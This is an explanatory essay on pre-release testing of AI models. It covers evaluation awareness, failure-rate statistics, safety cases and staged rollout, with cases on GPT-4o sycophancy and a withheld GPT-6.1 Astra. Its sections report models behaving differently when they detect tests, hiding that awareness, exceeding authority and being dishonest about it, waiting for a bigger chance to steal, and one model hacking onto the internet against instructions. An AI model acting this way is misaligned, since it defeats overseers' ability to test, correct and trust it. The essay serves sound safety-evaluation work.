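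Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

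The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to matter most. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as an attacker's text. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, so harder tasks may explain some of the gap.

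*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also found that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of its limits. Given these results, a developer can't forecast the failure rate in deployment by adding a fixed allowance for awareness to the rate measured in a test. The test can overstate or understate the deployment rate, depending on what the model thinks the testers want.

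### Making tests harder to recognise

Of the remedies with published figures, replaying real conversations is the most effective, but it works best for chat. Agents' environments contain many more details that can reveal a test. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model may detect inconsistent replies from simulated tools even when the conversation is real. An environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers have to measure test awareness again for each candidate.

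When situations are too rare to replay, testers can make invented scenarios more realistic. AISI built a tool on Petri to simulate realistic deployment environments and used it to test whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research. Igor Ivanov, who designs similar tests, found that Petri's measures against awareness work well at reducing how often models say they are being tested. But in a forum comment, Ivanov adds that models still identify the transcripts as tests when asked to classify them. Although a comment is weak evidence, it agrees with the GPT-5.2 figures, in which the classification rate was far higher than the rate of spontaneous remarks.

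Testers can also remove particular clues. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated this awareness even in capable models. This change is easy to make, but if customers' prompts contain such instructions, removing them makes the test less like deployment.

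Training the model not to mention tests would be a mistake because it could teach the model to hide that it recognizes them. Graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning for the same reason, since the model could learn to hide what it is thinking. OpenAI warns that training against a probe could also teach a model to avoid detection.

If a model can still tell that a scenario is a test, testers can run the scenario many times and compare the model's behaviour in runs where it mentions being tested with its behaviour in the rest. A large difference suggests that the model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. A small difference doesn't rule this out, because the model may have recognised the test in both groups but mentioned it in only one.

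Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning can leave its test-specific behaviour in place. They trained models to use Python type hints, optional labels that describe the data in a program, more often in situations that looked like tests. Type hints are harmless and easy to count. The researchers then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The rate of type hints was still 7.0 per cent higher in tests than in simulated deployment for the main model, and 65.3 per cent higher for a smaller one. Because the researchers had deliberately trained both models to do this, the figures don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary models.

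**Consistent behaviour.** Because models are likely to get better at recognising tests, some researchers would rather reduce the other bracketed term in the formula, the difference in behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this goal evaluation invariance. Anthropic already asks Claude, in its written principles, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

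It is hard to tell whether the training works. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations, on transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of them, a judging model flagged a concrete choice as shaped by awareness of a test, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic reports little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't adjust the test results up or down.

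Adding a sentence about testing, as peralice did, directly checks whether a model behaves consistently, but the check fails if the model already suspects a test, because the sentence then adds no information and the model's behaviour won't change. The small drop for Fable 5.1 could mean that the model behaves consistently, or that it had already recognised the test. Testers need at least one version of the task that the model believes is real use.

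### Opportunities that exist only after release

Even if a developer solved all these problems and built tests that looked exactly like real use, the tests would still have to omit some conditions of deployment, because including them would make the tests unsafe. For example, the invoice agent's imitation bank is harmless because no money moves. An agent with access to a second bank could check whether its payment had arrived, and the test could pass that check only by moving real money.

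Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the strongest form of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They consider AI systems far more capable than today's, which could defeat any human attempt to stop them. Developers have to do all their testing before a system becomes that capable, while they can still repair its failures. Failures after that point matter most, because they may leave nobody able to make repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach after launch. They conclude that nobody should build such a system with anything like current methods.

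The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same gap as a problem of generalisation in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), part of a series of essays on alignment. He separates safe inputs, where a model has no real chance of successfully going rogue, from dangerous inputs, where it does. Developers can observe as much behaviour as they like on safe inputs, but on dangerous ones the model has to behave well from the start. In his outline of a solution, developers would:

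- get the model to follow instructions on safe inputs, and evaluate this accurately;
- make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour to mislead them;
- study how behaviour generalises until they can be justifiably confident about dangerous inputs;
- give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) considers the complementary approach of restricting what a model can do so that fewer of the situations it faces are dangerous.

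If deployment gives a model a real chance to take control, no safe test can be as severe, so the severity assumption doesn't apply. Test results alone then can't justify confidence in the model. The developer also needs a reason to think that its behaviour won't change when the opportunity is real. The model may still behave well, just as pilots who train in simulators usually fly real aircraft well.

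Deliberate misconduct depends on whether the model believes the opportunity is real. A convincing imitation of one can therefore provide some of the missing evidence, so the remedies for evaluation awareness also partly answer Yudkowsky and Soares. These remedies weaken as models get better at checking whether a situation is real. Imitations help less with unplanned mistakes, which can happen in situations that no tester thought to imitate.

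One reply is that developers can give a model power gradually. The invoice agent can start with a limit of €50, which then rises to €500 and later €5,000. Each step gives it a real opportunity to misbehave while keeping the possible loss small, and its behaviour at one step is evidence about how it will behave at the next.

This works well for carelessness, misunderstood instructions and impulsive cheating, which also occur when the stakes are low. It works less well for a model that can wait for a better opportunity. Suppose an agent wants money and could steal €5,000 now, with a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and losing its job. If it keeps the job, it expects to control €1 million next month. Stealing now has an expected loss of €100,000, so the agent doesn't steal, and its record looks the same as an honest agent's.

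But waiting requires great consistency. If the agent handles a million invoices at the lower limit and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lapse on each, the developer should expect about 100 lapses. Current models don't seem able to wait that consistently. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, apparently gave themselves away just to learn how a scorer worked. Gradual release is therefore a good approach for models like these, as long as someone looks for the lapses, the steps are small compared with the growth in the model's abilities, and no single failure is beyond repair. The last condition fails for the systems Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. It can also fail earlier, for example if a model copies its weights to a computer the developer doesn't control.

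**Evidence from a model's internals.** Another reply is that developers needn't wait for a real opportunity if they can tell from a model's activations what it would do. A reliable probe for deception would expose the patient agent while it was still behaving well.

Today's tools can support a limited version of this claim. They can reveal that a model is aware of a test even when it doesn't say so, and steering can show whether that awareness affects its behaviour. But they aren't reliable enough to justify approving a model. Detection with an AUROC a little above 0.7 still produces many errors, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detecting a test, changing behaviour and responding to steering were only weakly linked in open models. Heidari and colleagues report that strong steering can make a model produce empty or degenerate answers. According to thezvi,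 steering made Opus 4.6 say less about tests but had little effect on its unstated awareness.

Researchers can calibrate a probe only on situations they can create safely, so the probe, like the behavioural tests, has to work the first time a model has a real chance to do serious harm. A probe is still worth having, because a model would have to pass both the behavioural tests and the probe to go undetected. This advantage lasts only if the developer keeps the probe out of training.

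## How many trials a release claim needs

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, a test without failures only rules out failure rates above a certain limit, which depends on the number of trials.

Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

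(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the true rate is above the limit, fewer than 1 in 20 such tests will end without a failure.

ON Semiconductor (2021) reports such a test for a car headlight chip, which it qualified under AEC-Q100, the car industry's standard for chips. The test exposed 77 parts from each of three production lots to 110 °C and 85 per cent humidity for 264 hours, and none failed. With no failures in 231 parts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.3 per cent. That rate would be far too high on the road, but it applies to the test, where heat and moisture age a chip much faster than normal use does.

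Conversations don't age a model, so a developer needs far more of them. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.003 per cent takes about 100,000 conversations without a failure (3/0.00003), assuming someone would notice a single failure. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour above roughly this rate. They assumed their audit would be certain to find a new behaviour only if it occurred at least 10 times in the sample, which raises the requirement to about 524,000 conversations. They also allowed for up to 10 new behaviours and wanted a 95 per cent chance of catching them all, which raises it to about 667,000. They had about 700,000 and found nothing new. Under the same assumptions, 200,000 replayed answers would be enough to rule out only new behaviours above 0.01 per cent.

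A test of any practical size will usually miss much rarer failures. If one conversation in 10 million goes wrong, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a million conversations is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or 9.5 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the developer needs 30 million conversations.

If the test produces failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 17 for ten. A developer who repairs the model after a failure has to start counting again. Testing many candidates and releasing one that passes also weakens the claim. If ten candidates all have failure rates exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one will pass is 40 per cent.

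### From a rate to a number of failures

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. The table uses one billion.

| Failure rate | Trials without failure needed to rule it out | Expected failures in a billion uses |
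|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.003% | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |

A fault with a 90 per cent chance of going undetected in a million-conversation test could therefore occur 100 times a day. If n trials produce no failures, the expected number of failures in N uses could still be as high as 3N/n. Even if a test as large as a day's use found no failures, three a day would remain possible.

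### What breaks the calculation

The 231 headlight chips came from only three lots, so the trials may not be independent. If a manufacturing fault affects whole lots, the company has tested three lots rather than 231 parts, and three good lots can't rule out a bad-lot rate as high as 63 per cent.

The test plan for the invoice agent has the same weakness. It includes 50 attacks in each of 200 scenarios, or 10,000 in all. If the attacks were independent and all failed, the upper limit on their success rate would be 0.03 per cent. But if the scenario largely determines whether an attack works, the other 49 attacks in each scenario add little information, and the developer can say only that at most 1.5 per cent of such scenarios are vulnerable. When no attack succeeds, the results can't show how strongly the attacks depend on one another, so it is safer to count scenarios.

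**Graders that make mistakes.** Suppose a grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers. Then

flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

For example, a model might misbehave in 1 of every 10,000 answers, and its grader might catch 90 per cent of these cases but wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of good answers. In a million answers, the grader flags 90 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 good answers. The flagged rate is about eleven times the true rate, and only 8 per cent of the flags are correct. If the next model misbehaves twice as often, the number of flags rises by only 8 per cent, so the developer could easily overlook the change.

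The developer can solve the equation for p, but the result depends heavily on f. If f is 0.11 per cent and the developer uses 0.1 per cent, the estimate is more than twice the true rate. A better method is to have people check the 1,090 flagged answers. If they confirm 90, dividing by 0.9 gives the correct total of 100.

Human checks of flagged answers don't reveal the failures the grader missed, so to estimate s, the developer needs a separate set of known failures that resemble the real ones. If the grader catches only half of all failures, a test with no flags gives a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent, either of which would lower s for graders that rely on the model's reasoning.

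**Use that differs from the sample.** The limit applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose a new tool attracts a kind of request that was missing from the sample, and these requests make up 1 per cent of use and fail 1 per cent of the time. They add 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, over three times the 0.003 per cent limit that the test seemed to establish. Differences between the test environment and deployment can make the limit equally misleading, as happened with OpenAI's calculator-hacking forecast.

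### Testing risky inputs more often

A developer who knows where failures are likely can test more of those inputs and then correct for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

The sum runs over all n trials, and yᵢ is 1 if trial i fails and 0 if it doesn't. An input that is 500 times as common in the test as in use counts for 1/500 as much.

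Suppose 0.1 per cent of conversations in deployment are risky, 1 in 1,000 of these goes wrong, and the others never do. The overall failure rate is one in a million. In an ordinary sample of 200,000 conversations, the developer should expect 0.2 failures and will probably see none. If the developer instead makes half of the sample risky, the expected number is 100. Each failure is then weighted by the risky share in deployment divided by the risky share in the sample, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/200,000, or one in a million. An ordinary sample would need 100 million conversations to produce 100 failures.

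This precise estimate covers only the risky conversations. The 100,000 ordinary ones without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.003 per cent, 30 times the estimate. A single failure among them would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate from 1 to 11 in a million. The developer also has to know how common risky conversations are in use. If their share is really 0.2 per cent, the true rate is twice the estimate.

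Williams and colleagues suggest this method for future versions of deployment simulation, although it can't make up for new uses missing from the old conversations.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A prompt that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that haven't happened yet:

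1. They take between 100 and 1,000 prompts and estimate each one's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They can sample many answers to each prompt, or calculate the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities, which is much cheaper.
2. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
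3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. They extend this line to a share of 1 in n to forecast the worst prompt among n.

If the line is ln(1/n) = aψ + b, the forecast is

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The slope a is negative because high scores are rare. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line holds for many kinds of random quantity but not all.

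Suppose that in testing, 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in prompts cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore elicit the behavior with a probability of 10^−1.78, or about once in 60 attempts. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts only once would almost certainly not have seen the behavior.

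Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is, and the simpler method produced them 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the line through the top ten scores.

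These figures are for the probability of one specific harmful text. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale keywords, and the average error was only a factor of 1.5. They then used multiple-choice questions to test which of 100,000 system prompts would make a model choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. When no system prompt in the test sample had made the model prefer the bad option, forecasts of the worst case were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. However, a model may act differently when it has to decide for itself what to do than when it picks from a list.

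The method has worked for extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but couldn't check. The forecast depends on only the ten worst test prompts, so another sample could give a rather different line. The method also assumes that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, whereas real attackers adapt. It can't predict a fault whose trigger is unlike anything in the test, such as a secret code word, because the ten worst prompts contain no information about it.

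### The limits of testing software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA's Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure must therefore be about 10 billion hours. One copy would have to run for 1.1 million years before one failure would be expected, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years. Establishing the rate with 95 per cent confidence would take three times as long, even if no copy failed.

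Extrapolating from earlier repairs doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli studied a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one repair and 0.08 per cent after six. If that pace continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to combine several programs. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and the majority decides, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs, provided the failures are independent. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often failures coincide is no easier. To show that a model and its monitor fail together less than once in 10 billion runs, a developer would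 need 30 billion runs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a program will continue to work. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failure. If a model has given a million test answers without a failure and then gives a billion a day in use, it has an even chance of failing within the first minute and a half.

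Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly, such as the invoice agent. If the agent pays 200 invoices a day, a million simulated invoices amount to almost 14 years of work. If it handles them all correctly, and they are independent and resemble real invoices, the developer can put an upper bound of 3 in a million on its failure rate, or about 0.2 failures a year. A chatbot with a billion queries a day receives a million in 86 seconds, so the same number of tests supports a much weaker claim about a day's use.

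### Evidence beyond testing

Littlewood and Strigini accept other kinds of evidence but find that each has limits. For example, if a developer's last n products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92 per cent after ten successes. This also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure similarity between programs.

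A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no test can. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems should go through formal mathematical checks, and that engineers must design them to make such checks feasible. But a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For a large language model, it is hard even to state what the proof should show, since nobody has a formal definition of an honest answer.

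Engineers can also make small changes to a design with a long record of safe use. This works best when the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways, which a trained model's weights don't. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In their example, an engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to claim that it will probably run for a million hours without failing must already believe nearly as much before the test starts.

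A forerunner of the aviation software standard DO-178C set no numerical limit on software errors because its writers didn't trust the available methods of estimating them. It relied on good engineering practice, which Littlewood and Strigini consider insufficient. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

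Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't rely on extremely dependable software. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, designers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

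The invoice agent's payment limit is a few lines of ordinary code that reject any payment above €5,000. Engineers can check those lines far more thoroughly than the model's weights. If the agent makes at most 0.2 wrong payments a year, the expected loss is at most about €1,100 a year.

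## Deciding on release and widening use in stages

However many tests a developer runs, it ends up with estimates, upper limits and a few findings that can't be expressed as numbers. Someone then has to decide whether the model is good enough to release, often with a launch date already planned.

### Setting the bar before the results

Developers should choose their thresholds, and decide how to treat uncertainty, before they see any results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing score. Suppose a developer will accept at most 10 lies about tools per 100,000 answers and replays 200,000 conversations. A model exactly at the threshold would produce 20 lies on average. If the developer passes any model with 20 or fewer, one with a true rate of 12 per 100,000 will pass about a quarter of the time. If the developer instead requires the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on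 the model's rate to be below the threshold, the model can tell at most 12 lies. If the developer also allows for real rates 1.5 times as high as simulated ones, which was OpenAI's median forecasting error, the maximum is 7. A developer who hasn't chosen between these limits in advance can pick whichever one the model meets.

A fixed limit on how common a fault can be prevents small increases from adding up over many releases, which can happen if the developer compares each model only with its predecessor. If the developer tolerates a 5 per cent increase in some fault at every release, the fault could be 63 per cent more common after ten releases.

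For dangerous abilities such as hacking, OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's top management can reject this advice, so the group can't block a release itself, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. By contrast, OpenAI's guidelines for training runs let any one of several senior leaders veto a run. Colleagues can't outvote a worried expert who holds this veto, but everyone who holds it works for the company that wants to launch the model.

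### What a safety case adds

A safety case has to include an argument for why passing the tests makes a model safe to use, not just a list of the tests it passed. For the invoice agent, the claim might be that wrong payments will cost the company at most about €1,100 a year on average. The argument is that the agent makes at most 0.22 wrong payments a year on average and can't pay more than €5,000 at a time. The evidence is a million simulated invoices processed without an error and a check of the code that enforces the payment limit.

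Once the argument is written down, a reviewer can look for gaps. For example, an attacker might persuade the agent to split a fraudulent invoice for €50,000 into ten payments. Each would be within the limit, but the total loss would be far higher than the safety case allows. The test scores would not reveal this gap, because the mistake is in the reasoning that connects them to the claim.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares that tradition with recent proposals for AI and finds that AI researchers have adopted the term but little of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. Most of the AI proposals concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished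 model. Their case for safety is, in effect, that the developer tested the model and found nothing wrong. An aircraft maker has to show that its engineers made careful choices throughout the design, and a series of test flights without a crash would not be enough.

Feakins and colleagues also fault how the arguments are built. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on test results, with no reasoning to connect the two. Another proposal would turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, although the method is meant to let each developer argue from its own circumstances. A third approach uses separate cases for stages such as pre-training, which makes it harder to see how a choice at one stage affects the next.

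A safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that exists to justify a decision people have already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases on similar grounds and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development.

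OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 address part of the criticism, since the review begins with the training data and a colleague has to write a dissenting report. But they cover only reinforcement learning, so they also divide the argument in the way that Feakins and colleagues dislike. Even if a developer records every choice it made in training, it may still not know why the resulting weights behave as they do, whereas an aircraft engineer can explain why a particular wing design carries its load. AI safety cases will therefore probably have to rely on test results more heavily than those for aircraft.

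### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite a warning from some of its own testers. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

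OpenAI did test the combined model, in four ways.

| Test | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No reason to block the release | They dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide |
| Hands-on use by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style |
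| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model | Ratings and usage figures couldn't separate flattery from help |

OpenAI relied on favourable numbers over a few people's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The mistake was to treat all four results as evidence about the same question. If a test would come out well whether or not the model flatters people, a good result is no reason to doubt a tester who suspects flattery.

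Some invented probabilities show how OpenAI could have weighed the evidence. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and experts report that something feels off for 60 per cent of faulty updates and 15 per cent of good ones. Their report then multiplies the odds of a fault by 4, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31 per cent. The automated evaluations don't measure the fault, so their results leave the odds unchanged. If 80 per cent of flattering models do well in an A/B test and only 60 per cent of the others do, the good A/B result that persuaded OpenAI to launch would have raised the probability of a fault to 37 per cent.

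The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback showed that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night, which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable.

Before the rollback, OpenAI had used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress, and had rarely treated the results as grounds to stop a launch. Afterward, it promised that these faults, as well as problems with reliability or personality, could block a release even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It added sycophancy evaluations to the release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to announce small updates and explain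 their known limitations. It hadn't actively announced the April update because it had expected the change to be subtle.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a similar choice and made the opposite decision. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and completing difficult tasks without human help. It was also less "lazy", meaning it kept working when it met an obstacle.

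But compared with GPT-6 Astra, it was less honest with users about its actions and more likely to exceed its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. For example, a user might ask an agent to repair a program on a server that the agent has no permission to enter. A lazy agent gives up, while an overeager one finds a colleague's password and finishes the job. The agent should report the problem and ask how to proceed, but a test that counts only completed tasks would reward the overeager agent. A developer needs both a minimum for completed work and a maximum for unauthorised actions, since a model can meet either one by failing the other.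 Overreach is more harmful when the agent is dishonest about it, because users can't correct an action they don't know about.

The published explanation consists of Jain's interview and statement, which give no test scores, thresholds or numbers of trials. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model failed to meet a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, or whether managers judged the results after seeing them. A system card normally accompanies a release, so a cancelled model may never get one. The public may then learn least about the models that did worst, although their results would be useful to other developers.

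The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, because the company cancelled the launch over faults in the model's behaviour even though its abilities had improved. In remarks reported by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the cancellation as a normal business decision, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI was under some pressure to launch, because its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, was a day away. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers who wanted OpenAI's best model already had a good one. A model with the same faults and no adequate predecessor would be a better test of the policy.

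### From the sandbox to the public

Release is usually a series of decisions. Before a model moves from one of OpenAI's three stages to the next, reviewers ask whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The table splits the last stage, external deployment, in two and adds the evidence a developer could reasonably demand, based on the methods described so far.

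| Stage | Who uses the model | Evidence needed before the stage begins |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed research | Researchers and automated tests, without live internet access | Safety documentation for the training run, and a sandbox that has withstood attacks by strong models |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Good results in alignment tests, monitors that can follow the model's reasoning, and someone able to stop it |
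| Limited release | A small share of users, or selected customers | The full set of tests on the exact public configuration, repairs for serious faults found by employees, and a rehearsed rollback |
| Wider release | Everyone | Rates in the small group that agree with the forecasts, and no unexplained serious incidents |

During research, OpenAI can't yet count on the model to behave well, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. According to the Chinese news site IT Home, employees then give the model wider access, including to the internet, Slack (the company's messaging system), code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI must then rely less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring. For research work, OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works inside the software that runs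 the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

Internal deployment can hurt outsiders even though no customers are involved, so it shouldn't be treated as just another test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes one incident with the long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its employees in July 2026. The model was told to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such incidents to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

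A model that helps to build its successors could falsify results or introduce faults into research code, and a malicious employee could misuse a version without safeguards. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) therefore argues that testing just before public release is too late. It adds that even storing a powerful model's weights can pose an unacceptable risk, because someone may steal them. Moving a model from research to internal use needs its own threshold, and for the most capable models this decision may matter more than the decision to release publicly.

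Internal use still provides useful evidence. It exposed failures of the long-running model that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. When OpenAI restored limited access, it gave employees a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it. However, employees are unusual users. They know what the model is supposed to do, they mostly do technical work, and few of them will ask it for emotional support.

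### Small releases and rollback

A limited release can take the form of an A/B test, in which software randomly gives some users the new version and the rest the old one. Because chance decides who gets which, a difference between large groups is probably due to the model. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

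n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

answers. If the share of bad ratings rises from 2 to 2.2 per cent, that is about 81,000 answers per group. If a rare fault doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000, it is about 2.4 million, and a grader has to find the cases, because users may not notice or report them.

A service that handles a billion queries a day can collect these numbers quickly, because 1 per cent of its traffic is 10 million queries a day. Starting with a small group also limits the damage from a fault. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 100,000 and developers take four days to notice it and undo the release, about as long as OpenAI took with GPT-4o. For this service, a full release would produce 40,000 bad answers, and a 1 per cent release would produce 400.

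Some faults still won't show in time:

- **Faults that users like.** Flattery can improve ratings, so a longer test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the GPT-4o update.
- **Slow faults.** Emotional dependence may take months to develop. Even the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning needed a session that had been idle for an hour.
- **Faults that depend on load.** A server handling a small trial may process requests in smaller batches, which can hide errors like the one in Anthropic's shortcut for choosing tokens.
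- **Faults between agents.** If 1 per cent of agents use the new model and agents meet at random, only one meeting in 10,000 is between two of them. After full release, every meeting is.
- **Faults that wait.** A model with a hidden trigger, or one that behaves well until it has more power, will pass any trial that ends too early.

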